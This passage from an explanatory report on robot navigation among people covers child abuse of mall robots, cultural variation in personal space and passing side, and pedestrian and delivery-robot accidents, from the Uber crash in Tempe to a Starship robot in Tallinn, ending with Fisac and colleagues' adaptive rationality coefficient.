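Brščić and colleagues combined their formula with a simulator of how pedestrians move, so that the robot could compare the risk of abuse if it stayed with the risk elsewhere. When the risk became too high, the robot headed for a safer place, such as a busier part of the mall. In a field test there, children abused the robot less when it used this method.

Two of the same researchers later acknowledged a drawback of the method. In *Expressing Anger with Robot for Tackling the Onset of Robot Abuse*, Nishiwaki, Brščić and Kanda (2024) point out that the robot had to interrupt its task to escape. Children could therefore still stop it working, even if they no longer kicked it.

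### A robot that shows anger

Nishiwaki and colleagues looked for a way to make the child stop instead. They designed three displays of anger for a robot with arms and a voice:

- Furious: it spoke loudly, quickly and at a higher pitch, turned from side to side and swung an arm as if to shake the child off.
- Quiet: it looked down, lowered the pitch of its voice and moved its arm as though clenching a fist.
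- Scolding: it pointed at the child and lectured them in adult language.

A score from 0 to 100 controlled how angry the robot appeared. It rose by 2 points for each second that somebody blocked the robot and fell by half a point for each second that nobody did. Mild anger began at 65 and strong anger at 95. A child who stood still in front of the robot would see mild anger after 32.5 s and strong anger after 47.5 s. From the maximum score, the robot took 70 s without being blocked to stop appearing angry.

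In a laboratory in Japan, 23 children aged seven to nine each met the robot four times, once with each kind of anger and once with only polite requests. The researchers gave it a different hat and name tag each time so that it would seem like a new robot. An adult helper first showed the child how to block the robot, then sat in a corner and let the child do as they liked.

On average, children blocked the robot 4.65 times when it acted polite and 2.91 times when it acted furious, a drop of 37%. The quiet and scolding displays had no statistically significant effect. None of the displays significantly reduced the total time children spent blocking the robot, partly because a few children kept blocking it for a long time whatever it did.

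The children understood that the robot was angry in all three cases, so recognising anger was not enough to stop them. Nishiwaki and colleagues suspect that the furious robot worked because it frightened them. In interviews, nine children called it scary, compared with seven for the scolding robot and five for the quiet one. However, the researchers did not measure fear directly, and the difference between nine and seven is too small to explain much.

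Curiosity often outweighed fear. Thirteen of the children said they were curious about the robot's behaviour or found it funny. One said, "It was scary, but I wanted to hear what the robot would say." An angry outburst from the robot may reward a child like this.

The robot also registered interference only when someone stood in front of it, so it did not respond to the many children who followed behind or walked alongside. One child found this strange, because a person would be bothered by someone following them.

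The helper's demonstration makes these results harder to apply to a mall. Some children may have blocked the robot because an adult had just shown them how, although they mostly ignored the helper afterwards. Nishiwaki and colleagues note that children in real malls also tend to copy other people, but those people are other children, and a group might find an angry robot more entertaining than a child alone would.

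Even if anger worked reliably, it might not be acceptable. Nishiwaki and colleagues suggest that it could be justified in a school, if parents and teachers agreed, because children who get used to mistreating a robot might become more willing to bully people. But they also note that people could teach children not to abuse robots, just as they teach them not to mistreat animals, and that nobody has settled who would be responsible if a robot frightened a child too much. The evidence for deliberately frightening children is weak, because the effect was so small and they detected none on the total time.

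### Keeping away from children

Moving away is gentler than shouting, but it can still treat children unfairly. In the Osaka recordings, 166 of the 185 interactions were not abusive. A robot that left whenever the formula gave a 0.084 probability of abuse would move away from about 12 pairs of children for each case of abuse it avoided. The other 11 pairs might have wanted directions or just a closer look at the robot.

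How much it matters that a robot wrongly avoids a child depends on the robot's job. A child loses nothing when a delivery robot takes another route. But if a mall robot is there to answer questions and leaves to avoid children, it serves adults and turns away children who have done nothing wrong, because other children misbehaved in similar circumstances.

Slowing down near a school also treats children as a group, but the delay falls on the car's passengers. Driving 100 m at 10 mph instead of 17 mph adds about nine seconds to a journey. No child loses access to anything, and the lower speed protects children the car hasn't detected as well as those it has. Extra caution around children is therefore much easier to justify than withdrawing from them.

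A robot could also ask a nearby adult for help. Nishiwaki and colleagues cite laboratory experiments in which a robot's emotional reactions prompted bystanders to step in when someone mistreated it. Only two people were present in those experiments and the robots were small, so it is unclear whether busy shoppers would do the same. If they did, the robot could stay where it was and leave the discipline to a person.

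A robot must also be able to tell children from adults to treat them differently. If it relied on height, it could mistake a short adult or someone in a wheelchair for a child and move away from them. It would also give no extra room to children it failed to recognize as children.

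## Does personal space learned in one culture hold in another?

A robot can use height as a rough clue to whether someone is a child, but it has no comparable clue to how much room an adult expects. Roboticists therefore often use Edward T. Hall's distances, such as the 1.2 m boundary of the personal zone. Hall set these out in his 1966 book *The Hidden Dimension*, after observing and interviewing middle-class adults, mostly from the north-eastern United States. He warned that the figures did not represent even Americans in general, so his evidence does not support treating them as constants in Tokyo or Riyadh. The figures also describe distances between people who are communicating, whereas a robot mostly passes people without stopping.

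Hall thought people in the "contact" cultures of Southern Europe, Latin America and the Arab countries stood closer and touched more than people in North America, Northern Europe and Asia. Sorokowska, Sorokowski and colleagues (2017) point out in *Preferred Interpersonal Distances* that much of the support for this division was anecdotal, and that many early studies compared foreign and native students in the United States.

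### A survey of 42 countries

In 2013 Sorokowska and colleagues recruited 8,943 people at 53 sites in 42 countries, looking for ordinary community members instead of students. Each person saw a drawing of two figures, A and B, with a scale from 0 to 220 cm between them. They imagined being A and marked how close B could come while they still felt comfortable talking. They did this for a stranger, an acquaintance and someone close to them.

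The average distance people kept from strangers ranged from under 90 cm in Argentina, Peru, Ukraine and Bulgaria to over 120 cm in Romania, Hungary and Saudi Arabia. Hall's division between contact and noncontact cultures fits Argentina and Peru but not Saudi Arabia, and it can't explain why Romania and Bulgaria, which share a border, are at opposite ends of the range. The Romanian average comes from only 56 people, 48 of them women. Romanians kept the greatest distance from strangers but were among those willing to stand closest to people they knew well, according to MinnPost's *How we define 'personal space' varies from person to person* (2017).

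Sorokowska and colleagues then estimated how much several factors mattered:

| Difference | Distance from a stranger | From an acquaintance | From someone close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average climate 10 °C warmer | 8 cm less | no clear effect | 13 cm more |
| Woman compared with man | 4 cm more | 3 cm more | no clear effect |
| 40 years older | no clear effect | 3 cm more | 3 cm more |

National development, collectivism, population growth and the prevalence of parasites had no clear effect on personal space. The difference between men and women also varied by country. In the distance kept from strangers, it was especially large in Switzerland, Malaysia, Saudi Arabia, Hong Kong, Brazil, Austria and India.

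All these effects are small compared with the differences between individuals. The size of those differences can be roughly inferred from the precision of the age estimate. For strangers, the age estimate had a standard error of 0.04 cm per year, and the participants' ages had a standard deviation of about 12 years. This implies that people's preferred distances varied around their national average with a standard deviation of roughly 0.04 × 12 × √8,943 ≈ 45 cm, though some of this is probably imprecision in marking a paper scale. If two countries average 90 cm and 120 cm and both vary this much, a person picked at random from the first will want more room than a person picked at random from the second about 32% of the time.

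The survey recorded preferences on paper, and people may behave differently when somebody actually walks up to them. It also didn't specify whether the approaching person was a man or a woman, and didn't cover robots.

### Walking in line in Germany and India

Experiments with moving people can show cultural differences that a drawing can't. In *Comparison of Pedestrian Fundamental Diagram Across Cultures*, Chattaraj, Seyfried and Chakroborty (2009) repeated the earlier German single-file experiment in Kanpur, India, with the same loop, instructions and group sizes. Walking alone, the Indians averaged 1.27 m/s and the Germans 1.24 m/s, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

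The walkers differed when they walked with others. Chattaraj and colleagues fitted a straight line, h = a + b·v, where h is the length of path each person takes up, v is their speed and a is the space they need when almost stopped. *Properties of pedestrians walking in line* (2011) later added French walkers to the comparison.

| Group | a | b | Path per person at 0.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 0.22 m | 0.89 s | 0.67 m |
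| Germany | 0.36 m | 1.04 s | 0.88 m |
| France | 0.45 m | 0.75 s | 0.83 m |

With 34 people in the loop, each has 0.51 m of path. At that spacing, the lines predict walking speeds of 0.33 m/s for the Indian group and 0.14 m/s for the German one. A robot that used the German line to forecast the Indian group's movement would predict that a person needs seven seconds to walk a metre, when they would actually need three.

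The difference may not be cultural. The Indian group was all male and walked outdoors, clockwise, while the German group included women and walked anticlockwise. The statistical test also overstates how certain the difference is, because it treated 139 Indian and 170 German measurements as independent when they came from the same few dozen people walking repeated laps. Speeds also varied more among the Indian walkers, from 0.63 to 1.11 m/s with 15 people in the loop, compared with 0.81 to 0.96 m/s among the Germans.

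The French paper found that French and German walkers began to react less strongly to the gap in front of them at about the same walking speed. It suggests there may be "a kind of universality" in how pedestrians behave.

### Which side people pass on

Countries differ more clearly in the side on which people pass each other than in the distance they keep. Marpally, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ACME*, recorded people and robots at eight sites in the United States, Germany, Spain, Singapore and Japan. At seven of the sites they also filmed from above, for 43.5 hours in total. For each pair of moving people who came within 4 m of each other, they noted where both were when they were closest.

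People in Germany and the United States mostly passed on the right. People in Japan and Singapore tended to pass on the left in open areas and wide corridors, but less so in narrow corridors. At the crowded Asian sites, a person's nearest neighbor was also more often directly in front or behind, because people followed one another in lanes.

People generally passed each other on the same side as they drive, but that doesn't prove that driving causes the habit. *Experimental study of the behavioural mechanisms underlying self-organization in human crowds* (2009) suggests that the habit is a self-sustaining convention, because two people avoid each other more easily if both favour the same side. The paper proposes checking this in densely populated places without cars. Physical differences don't seem to explain the habit. In *Go left or right?* (2019), Xiao, Gao and colleagues had people cross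 a circle to the opposite point, so that they all met in the middle. About 70% kept right, and handedness, sex and height made no significant difference.

Even where a convention exists, many people don't follow it. In *Experimental study on the evading behavior of individual pedestrians* (2019), participants in Japan walked down a corridor towards a box, and between 53% and 63% went left, depending on the box. The highest figure is 20 people out of 32. If people had no preference, at least 20 out of 32 would still go left about one time in nine.

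Marpally and colleagues also measured personal space, as the average distance between people at their closest. In open areas, the distance people kept in front of them was similar in every country, though slightly smaller in Germany and slightly larger in the United States. Side by side, people came closer together in corridors than in open areas. They warn against attributing differences between corridors at different sites to culture, since two corridors labelled "narrow" may not be the same width. Their speed comparisons have similar problems. Visitors to the Tokyo science museum walked slowly partly because they were looking at exhibits, while every recording in Bonn was outdoors.

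The same recordings show that a predictor can do worse outside the places it was trained on. Marpally and colleagues trained MoFlow on the ETH and UCY scenes, where the average displacement error (ADE) of the best of its 20 forecasts was 0.21 m. On the new recordings, the error was 0.31 m, or 0.54 m when counting only people who were moving. New layouts, camera positions and crowds could all have contributed to the increase, so it is not a measure of the effect of culture.

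### Studies with robots

In a 2014 online survey, Joosse and colleagues asked 181 people in China, the United States and Argentina how a robot should approach a small group of people. Respondents wanted it to stay out of their intimate zone. The Chinese respondents accepted closer approaches than the Americans did, and the Argentines answered more like the Americans. Hall's division predicts the reverse. The result also differs from the survey by Sorokowska and colleagues, in which Argentines were among those who stood closest to strangers. People may not want the same distance from a robot as from a person.

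*A framework for Culture-aware Robots based on Fuzzy Logic* (2018) describes a 2013 study in which Eresha and colleagues asked Arab and German participants to place a Nao, a small humanoid robot, at a suitable distance for a conversation. The Arab participants chose about 65 cm and the Germans about 85 cm. The direction of this difference agrees with Hall, but Saudi Arabia had one of the largest average distances from strangers in the 42-country survey. "Arab" may be too broad a category, or people may treat a knee-high robot differently from an adult stranger. The participants also controlled the distance by placing a stationary robot, but people can't control it when a robot drives past them.

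According to reviews cited in *SensHRPS* (2025), the distance people prefer also varies with the robot's size, direction of movement, facial expressions and social role, and people often want more space from taller or more human-like robots. Recent surveys across countries don't always measure distance. *How Do People Accept Robot in Public Space?* (2026) asked 176 people in Germany and 169 in Japan whether they accepted the presence of an autonomous cleaning robot, but their answers are weak evidence of how close it should come.

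### Michigan and Toulouse, with two different robots

The block-building study described earlier shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of culture, even when researchers design a study for two sites. Stratton and colleagues used the same task, room size, control software and top speed in Michigan and Toulouse. Participants in Michigan reported more discomfort, though they walked more smoothly and directly and got more done. Those in Toulouse cooperated more with the robot.

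The Toulouse participants may have seemed more accommodating because their robot was much larger. It weighed 227 kg, compared with 24.5 kg for the Michigan robot, and covered about four times as much floor. Stratton and colleagues suspect that people gave way to the large robot but ignored the small one, reaching past it to place their blocks. The small robot then tended to get stuck near the tables, where it repeatedly blocked people's way, which may explain the extra discomfort. The Michigan participants were also younger, and the paper doesn't report anyone's nationality.

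Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Bi3*, released recordings from 37 of these sessions, with 74 people and 10.5 hours of movement. The accompanying survey answers show that the difference in discomfort depended on how the robot behaved. These are average scores on a nine-point scale:

| Robot's forecast of people | Michigan | Toulouse |
|---|---|---|
| None: the robot ignored them | 2.79 | 3.12 |
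| They stand still | 2.73 | 2.42 |
| Constant velocity | 2.87 | 2.35 |
| CoHAN | 2.95 | 3.20 |
| Human Scene Transformer | 3.00 | 2.28 |

Discomfort was higher in Toulouse with two of the five controllers, including the one that ignored people. Robot size could explain this, since a 227 kg robot that ignores people, like the one in Toulouse, is more alarming than a 24.5 kg one, like the one in Michigan. Averaged over all five controllers, the sites differed by only about 0.2 points, while individual answers had standard deviations of 1.0 to 1.6 points. The Michigan averages also come from only 17 people, because participants there could withhold their answers. If willingness to share depended on how annoyed people were, those averages are biased.

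A better design would use both robots at both sites. Researchers could then compare Michigan with Toulouse for each robot and see whether the difference between the robots was the same in both places. To compare the two cultures, they would also need to recruit people of different ages and backgrounds, since the participants were mostly young people at research institutions.

Marpally and colleagues face a similar difficulty with seven robots at eight sites. Three of the sites, one in the United States and two in Japan, used a suitcase-shaped robot, but a person held it while walking, so passers-by mostly reacted to the person. The team now plans to run several robots in one location.

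### Setting the robot by country

The simplest remedy is to give a robot different settings in different countries. *SoGuDiff* (Schaible, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that lets an operator choose, without retraining it, how closely the robot passes people, which side it yields to and how much it defers to groups.

Country settings make most sense for the passing side. The convention belongs to the place, and a German visitor to Tokyo has to adapt to it too. The robot should still treat it as a starting belief instead of a rule. Suppose it begins with a belief of 0.7 that an oncoming person will keep right, and then sees them drift left in a way that is four times as likely if they intend to pass on the left. Its belief in the right falls to

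(0.7 × 1) / (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 4) ≈ 0.37

so it should now prepare for the left.

A country setting helps much less with distance. In a hypothetical airport, half the travellers come from a country where the preferred distance averages 90 cm and half from one where it averages 120 cm, with a standard deviation of 45 cm in each. A robot that used 105 cm for everybody would typically be wrong by about 47 cm. A robot that knew every traveller's nationality and used the right national average would still typically be wrong by 45 cm.

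That small gain would require the robot to guess where people come from. *Robot-Friendly Cities* (2019) points out that a robot designed to greet people in culturally appropriate ways might first need technology that tells races or cultures apart. Such a robot would judge people by appearance, which can't show where they grew up or what they prefer. It might stand closer to a woman after classing her as Latin American, even if she was born in Oslo and wanted more room. Using one setting for the whole building avoids this problem because the robot then treats everyone there alike.

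### Learning from the individual

A robot could instead start from a general figure and adjust it for each person. *A framework for Culture-aware Robots based on Fuzzy Logic* proposes using cultural information to set the robot's initial behaviour, which the robot then adapts as it switches between people or as one person changes over time.

If a robot initially estimates that a person prefers a distance of 120 cm, then sees them choose 80 cm, it might weight the two figures equally and move its estimate to 100 cm. After four such observations, with the initial estimate weighted the same as each observation, the new estimate would be (120 + 4 × 80) / 5 = 88 cm. This could work for a hospital robot that meets the same nurses every day. A pavement robot usually has only a few seconds with each stranger, and has passed them by the time it has seen how much room they take.

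Repeated observations also don't help if they reflect the available space rather than the person's preference. A nurse who passes at 80 cm in a narrow corridor may have had no room to keep farther away. If the robot takes this distance as her preference and approaches just as closely in a lobby, it will crowd her. It should learn only from places where people could have chosen a greater distance, or at least account for the available width.

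Fear causes the opposite error. Welsch, Wessels and colleagues (2021) questioned 136 people in Germany for *Physical distancing and the perception of interpersonal distance in the COVID-19 crisis* and found that preferred distances rose during the first wave of infections, then varied with infection rates. Two international surveys covering nearly 14,000 people, one from before the pandemic and one from mid-2021, showed a 54% increase. That would turn a preference of 90 cm into 1.39 m without any change of culture. *The space between us* reports that in Germany and Britain, feeling more threatened by the virus predicted a larger comfortable distance, but a greater actual threat did not.

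A person who stays 2 m from a robot may be afraid of it. If the robot treats that distance as a preference, it will keep away but remain just as frightening. Slowing down or making its path clearer might work better.

People in a hurry may also accept gaps they would normally avoid. Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied this in simulation in *PopNavShift*. They had a language model answer questions as 202 invented people, first with little time pressure and then with a deadline, and turned the answers into walking speeds, clearances and willingness to yield. Changing only the time pressure reversed which of two robot controllers ranked higher in 8.6% of comparisons based on the robot's travel time, and in 22.4% of those based on how much the robot delayed pedestrians. The simulated people's answers may not match real behaviour, so these percentages don't measure how strongly hurry affects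 actual pedestrians. But the results do show that a controller chosen for an unhurried crowd may be the wrong choice when the same people are in a hurry.

### Asking people

Asking people can show whether the distance they keep reflects preference, fear, hurry or lack of room, which watching alone can't. However, it matters who answers. In *Bi3*, Stratton and colleagues criticise collecting preferences online from people who have never met the robot. They instead questioned participants straight after each round. In an open comment, one participant complained that the robot "ended up staying in annoying places", which a greater passing distance would not necessarily solve.

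A robot can't stop every passer-by to ask how close it may come, and those who agree to answer may not be typical. An operator could still survey people in a hospital or station before choosing the robot's distance settings, and again after the robot has worked there for a while. The operator should look at the range of answers as well as the average, because a distance that suits most people may distress some. Staff who meet the robot daily could set their own distance, so the robot would not have to infer their culture.

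## What have robots on streets and pavements got wrong?

Accidents show what happens when a robot misjudges people outside a supervised trial, although few public reports describe what its software had inferred about them. In the best-documented case, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) sets out how the car's software labelled her and predicted her path at each moment before the crash.

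### Tempe: a label that kept changing

The car detected the woman 5.6 s before it hit her. Its software gave each object a label, such as vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other", then predicted the object's path from its past positions and the usual goal of objects with that label. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow the lane. It gave "other" objects no goal and treated them as stationary.

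Whenever the label changed, the software ignored the object's past positions. A single position is not enough to calculate a velocity, so after most changes the software predicted that the woman would stand still.

| Time before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 s | Other | Stays still |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Stays still |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
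| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between staying still and following the left lane |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Stays still |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 s | Other | Stays still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly ahead |

She was walking from the car's left to its right the whole time, but until the last 1.2 s no prediction showed her moving into the car's path. A constant-velocity model could have done better using just two of her positions. If she was walking at 1.4 m/s, it would have predicted that she would be 4.2 m further to the right after three seconds, more than the width of a typical lane.

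Keeping her past positions might not have been enough. Even when a label lasted long enough for the software to use those positions, the software predicted that she would follow the lane, because it assigned that goal to vehicles and bicycles. Its list of possible goals did not include her real one, just as the list in the earlier two-door example did not include the drinks machine.

The NTSB concluded that the software never labelled her a pedestrian because its design did not consider pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. The software gave pedestrians an explicit goal only when they were near a crosswalk. It could still predict a crossing elsewhere from someone's velocity, but only if it had continuously labelled them a pedestrian.

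### Why the car did not brake

A correct prediction could have prevented the crash even if it had come a few seconds after the car first detected her. Three seconds before impact, the car was about 56 m away. It needed about 42 m to stop from 45 mph, even with its software limiting braking to 7 m/s² and letting it build up by no more than 5 m/s² each second.

The software recognised the danger 1.2 s before impact, when the car was only about 22 m away. It then held off braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The software did not alert the operator during the delay. Afterwards, it could brake as hard as its limits permitted only if that would avoid the collision altogether. It was too late for that, so the car sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. It hit the woman at 39 mph.

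The delay and the all-or-nothing braking rule were faults in how the car was programmed to act, not in its inference. Uber later let braking increase by 20 m/s² each second. With that change and no delay, braking from 1.2 s before impact would have cut the collision speed to roughly 23 mph.

Uber relied on the operator to take over in an emergency, but she looked down for five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB named her distraction by her phone as the probable cause, and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It listed Uber's inadequate safety culture, the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as contributing factors.

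The Volvo that Uber had modified also had its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with its system switched on. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and slowed to under 10 mph before impact in the other three. These results are probably optimistic, because Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that its sensors worked perfectly.

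### What changed afterwards

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, its software kept an object's past positions after reclassifying it and allowed for the possibility that a pedestrian might cross outside a crosswalk. Uber also removed the one-second delay before braking, let the car brake hard even when that could only make a collision less severe, and left Volvo's emergency braking on. It put a second person in each car and limited the speed to 25 mph.

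In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software recognised the woman as a pedestrian from 88 m away, predicted that she would cross, and started braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. This suggests that Uber had fixed the faults investigators found. It is weaker evidence that the software would handle other unusual pedestrians, because the engineers already knew what this one would do.

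The changes also applied only to Uber's cars. Other companies may have avoided the same faults, but the public often can't check. For example, it can't check how Waymo's cars classify children.

### The wheelchair that moves backwards

A person pushing a bicycle doesn't clearly belong to either the "pedestrian" or the "bicycle" category. Software that has learned mostly from people on foot can have a similar problem with wheelchair users, and even software that recognises wheelchairs may predict that they all move in the same way.

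*Addressing Disability and Ableist Bias in AVs*, from the American disability rights organisation DREDF, gives a widely repeated example. A researcher tested a driving model on images of a friend who pushes her wheelchair backwards with her feet. The model failed to recognise the friend as a person and indicated that the vehicle should continue through the intersection, where it would have hit her.

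The researcher was Jutta Treviranus, director of the Inclusive Design Research Centre at OCAD University in Toronto, who described the test in a 2018 essay. She wrote that the developers expected the models to improve with more training on people in wheelchairs, but that the retrained models chose to drive into her friend with greater confidence.

The two versions suggest different causes. DREDF describes a failure to recognise a person. Treviranus's account would also fit a model that recognised the wheelchair but expected it to travel in the direction it faced. More data could make that mistake worse. Suppose a model starts with a belief of 0.8 that a wheelchair will move forwards, then sees a movement that is 20 times as likely if the chair is going backwards. Its belief in "backwards" rises to

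(0.2 × 20) / (0.2 × 20 + 0.8) ≈ 0.83

If more examples of ordinary wheelchair use raise the starting belief in "forwards" to 0.99, the same movement raises the belief in "backwards" to only 0.17.

The account is weak evidence. It is one person's description of an informal test that involved no real vehicle, and it omits the names of the models, the number of trials and the images. DREDF itself calls it anecdotal. Developers have good reason to test for this failure, but the account can't show how common it was in 2018 or whether current vehicles have the same problem.

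### Blocked ramps and unseen robots

A delivery robot can endanger a wheelchair user without mispredicting their path. In October 2019 Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student at the University of Pittsburgh who uses a wheelchair, reported that a Starship Technologies robot had stopped on the kerb ramp she needed to get off a busy road. The lights were changing while she was still in the road. The university paused testing of the robots.

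The most likely cause is a poor rule about where to wait. A robot that stops at the edge of a crossing can trap someone who needs the ramp, though it barely inconveniences people who can step up onto the kerb beside it. Even a perfect forecast of Ackerman's path would not have helped unless the robot also gave enough weight to keeping the ramp clear.

In September 2025 a video from West Hollywood showed a Serve Robotics robot stopping in the path of a man on a mobility scooter, after which the two collided. The video does not show whether the robot had failed to detect him, expected him to go round, or stopped for some other reason. Scooters are heavier than pedestrians and can't sidestep, so stopping suddenly in front of one is riskier than in front of someone on foot.

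Blind pedestrians can't see the movements a robot uses to show which side it will pass on. A robot that relies on pedestrians to help avoid collisions may therefore wait for a blind person who doesn't know it is there to move aside. It may also mistake the sweep of a white cane for a change of direction if its predictor wasn't trained on data from cane users. Blind people can detect a robot by its sound, but the sound has to be clear enough for them to work out where the robot is going.

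### The bus in Tallinn

At about 6 p.m. on 26 October 2026, a delivery robot entered a crossing in Tallinn, Estonia, against a red light. A bus driver braked sharply, and standing passengers fell. The city's transport company said up to nine people were injured, according to *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (Daily Baltic, 2026). *Delivery robot ran a red light, crashed and fled the scene* (Kaper, 2026) describes footage from the bus's camera that shows the bus hitting the robot and pushing it across the road.

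Starship, which developed and operated the robot, blamed the robot's reading of the traffic light. Pepe Aaviksoo, the company's chief operating officer, said the evening light was dim and an illuminated advertisement stood behind the signal, according to IT之家's *送货无人车闯红灯致9人受伤，Starship公司甩锅广告牌、否认肇事逃逸* (2026). Aaviksoo also said a light sensor had not worked properly and the company would fix it. Starship routed its robots away from the junction while it investigated, according to The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*.

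If Starship is right, the robot misread a traffic light, not anyone's intention. However, that explains only why it entered the road, not why it failed to stop for an approaching bus. It may not have detected the bus, or it may have detected it and assumed the driver would stop. Only the second would be a mistake about intention, and there is no public evidence for it.

The transport company also accused the robot of leaving before the police arrived. Starship denied that the robot had fled, saying it stayed for about ten minutes and that its support team helped move it off the road. Both accounts could be true if the police took more than ten minutes to arrive. Operators need a rule that keeps a robot near the scene of a collision but out of traffic.

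### Other accidents, and how little their causes are known

Tallinn also had a crash involving a remotely driven taxi, on 23 July. An operator about 15 km away stopped at a red light, then drove into the intersection, where the taxi collided with a car. Other traffic had blocked the car driver's view. The taxi company, Bliq, said the vehicle's systems had worked normally, according to IntelliNews' *Estonia's first remote taxi crash highlights legal grey areas*. On that account, this was a failure of remote operation, because a person decided to go. Estonian law treats the remote operator as the driver.

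In 2024, a Starship robot knocked over an Arizona State University employee after "abruptly changing direction", according to a police report described in the AI Incident Database. The robot may have failed to detect her, predicted her path wrongly, or turned to avoid something else, and the police description doesn't establish which.

*Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that a 73-year-old woman in Arizona is also suing Starship, alleging that one of its robots pushed her to the ground and rammed her repeatedly as she tried to get up. If her account is accurate, a plausible explanation is that the robot failed to detect her, since someone on the ground looks very different from someone walking, but the allegation alone does not establish the cause.

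To find out whether a robot misjudged someone's intention, investigators need to know what it detected, how it labelled the person and where it expected them to go. Uber gave the NTSB this information after the Tempe crash. When a pavement robot is involved in an incident, the public usually has only a video, a witness's account and a statement from the operator.

### What incident counts cannot show

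Companies publish figures that can be mistaken for safety rates. According to IT之家, Starship advertises that its robots drive themselves 99% of the time and have made more than ten million deliveries. The 99% figure measures how much human help the robots need, not how often they hurt anyone. The number of deliveries gives some idea of how much the robots are used, but not how far they have travelled.

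Even a rate of injuries per delivery would depend on how many injuries go unreported. Three known injuries in ten million deliveries would be one for every 3.3 million. If only one injury in 20 reaches the press, the true rate would be one for about every 170,000. The Machine Record's register bases its Tallinn entry on press reports, with no document from a regulator or court. The press is likely to report nine people falling on a bus, but a robot that forces a wheelchair user to turn back may leave no public record.

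Accident counts also rise as fleets grow. Enterprise Estonia's *Starship Technologies and Uber Eats launch autonomous delivery partnership* puts Starship's fleet at 2,700 robots and its 2027 target at 12,000. If Starship reaches that target and the accident rate per robot stays the same, the total will more than quadruple. A newspaper reader could easily mistake that for a sign that the robots had become more dangerous.

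Even complete accident records can mislead if nobody checks what the accidents have in common. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, Uber recorded 37 crashes and incidents involving its test cars in self-driving mode. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car. Someone reading that list might have worried about other drivers, or about test cars braking unexpectedly, but not about a test car hitting a woman walking a bicycle across the road, as happened in Tempe.

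Reporting requirements also differ between self-driving cars and pavement robots. After Tempe, the NTSB recommended requiring companies that test self-driving cars to submit safety assessments, which were voluntary at the time. In 2021 NHTSA began requiring companies to report crashes involving self-driving cars on public roads. That requirement covers motor vehicles, so it doesn't produce comparable records for small robots on pavements.

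Injuries per kilometre would not show whether the robots are as safe for disabled people as for others, because that comparison depends on how often the robots meet each group. Suppose wheelchair users make up 1% of the people a robot meets and 5% of those it hits. Their risk per encounter is then (5/1) / (95/99) ≈ 5.2 times everyone else's, even if the robot's overall injury rate per kilometre is low. To calculate this, an operator would have to record encounters as well as collisions, including cases where the robot blocked someone's way without touching them.

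## What can a robot do when its model of a person is wrong?

The software in Uber's test car kept forecasting the wrong path for the woman in Tempe. Developers can correct such a fault once they know about it, but they can't anticipate everyone a robot will meet. A robot therefore needs a way to notice that its forecasts are failing, or a safety margin that still holds when they fail.

### β as confidence in the model

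Researchers usually take a low rationality coefficient β to mean that a person acts almost at random. Fisac and colleagues proposed treating it as a sign that the robot's model of the person is poor. Someone who walks around a coffee spill is behaving sensibly, and looks irrational only to a robot whose model leaves out the spill. The robot should then treat its forecasts as less certain.

In the earlier two-door example, a step straight back told the robot nothing about which door the person wanted, but it is strong evidence about β. With β = 5 the step has a probability of about 0.0001, and with β = 0.1 about 0.30. If the robot starts with a belief of 0.5 in each value, its belief in the low one becomes

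(0.5 × 0.30) / (0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.9997

The forecast then widens. A robot that kept β = 5 would assign a probability of about 0.0001 to a second step back. After the update, that probability is about 0.30, so the robot also leaves room behind the person.

The robot regains confidence in its model much more slowly than it loses it. If the person now turns and walks straight to door A, each step favours β = 5 by less than three to one, so they will reach the door before the robot's confidence recovers. Fisac and colleagues reduce this problem by letting the belief drift back towards even odds between observations, which gives older steps less weight. They also use about ten values of β instead of two.

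The method can't detect a wrong model while the person's behaviour still fits it. Someone heading for the unlisted drinks machine walks exactly as if they were going to door A until they stop, so the robot's confidence in its forecast stays high until the forecast fails.

### A spill and an unknown goal

To test the idea, Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people in three set-ups. They then replayed the walks in a simulation where a quadcopter crossed the same space. The quadcopter either adapted β or kept it fixed at 0.05 or 10. Its planner rejected any position where it estimated the chance of a collision to be above 1%.

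| What the robot did not know | Distance from the person | Travel time |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: the person walked straight to a known goal | Similar for all three | Similar for all three |
| A spill that the person walked round | Greater with adaptive β | Shorter with adaptive β |
| The person's last goal | Similar for all three | Several seconds shorter with adaptive β |

Around the spill, the robot that always had low confidence also came closer to people than the adaptive one did, which is surprising because low confidence should make a robot careful. A very low β may spread the forecast so thinly that even places near the person fall below the 1% limit, but Fisac and colleagues did not test that explanation.

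The method assumes that people do not react to the robot, which is always true of replayed walkers. A real person who steps aside for the robot may appear to be taking a pointless detour. β then falls, and the robot keeps further away from that person.

The collision estimate can also be too low. The planner uses the highest risk at any single moment as the risk for the whole path. If the risk is 1% at each of ten moments, the estimate is 1%, but the true risk could be anywhere from 1% to 10%, depending on how much the collision scenarios at different moments overlap. Fisac and colleagues argue that constant replanning makes up for this, because the robot can change course as the estimated risk rises. That works only if the robot still has time and space to do so.

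### Planning for everything a person could do

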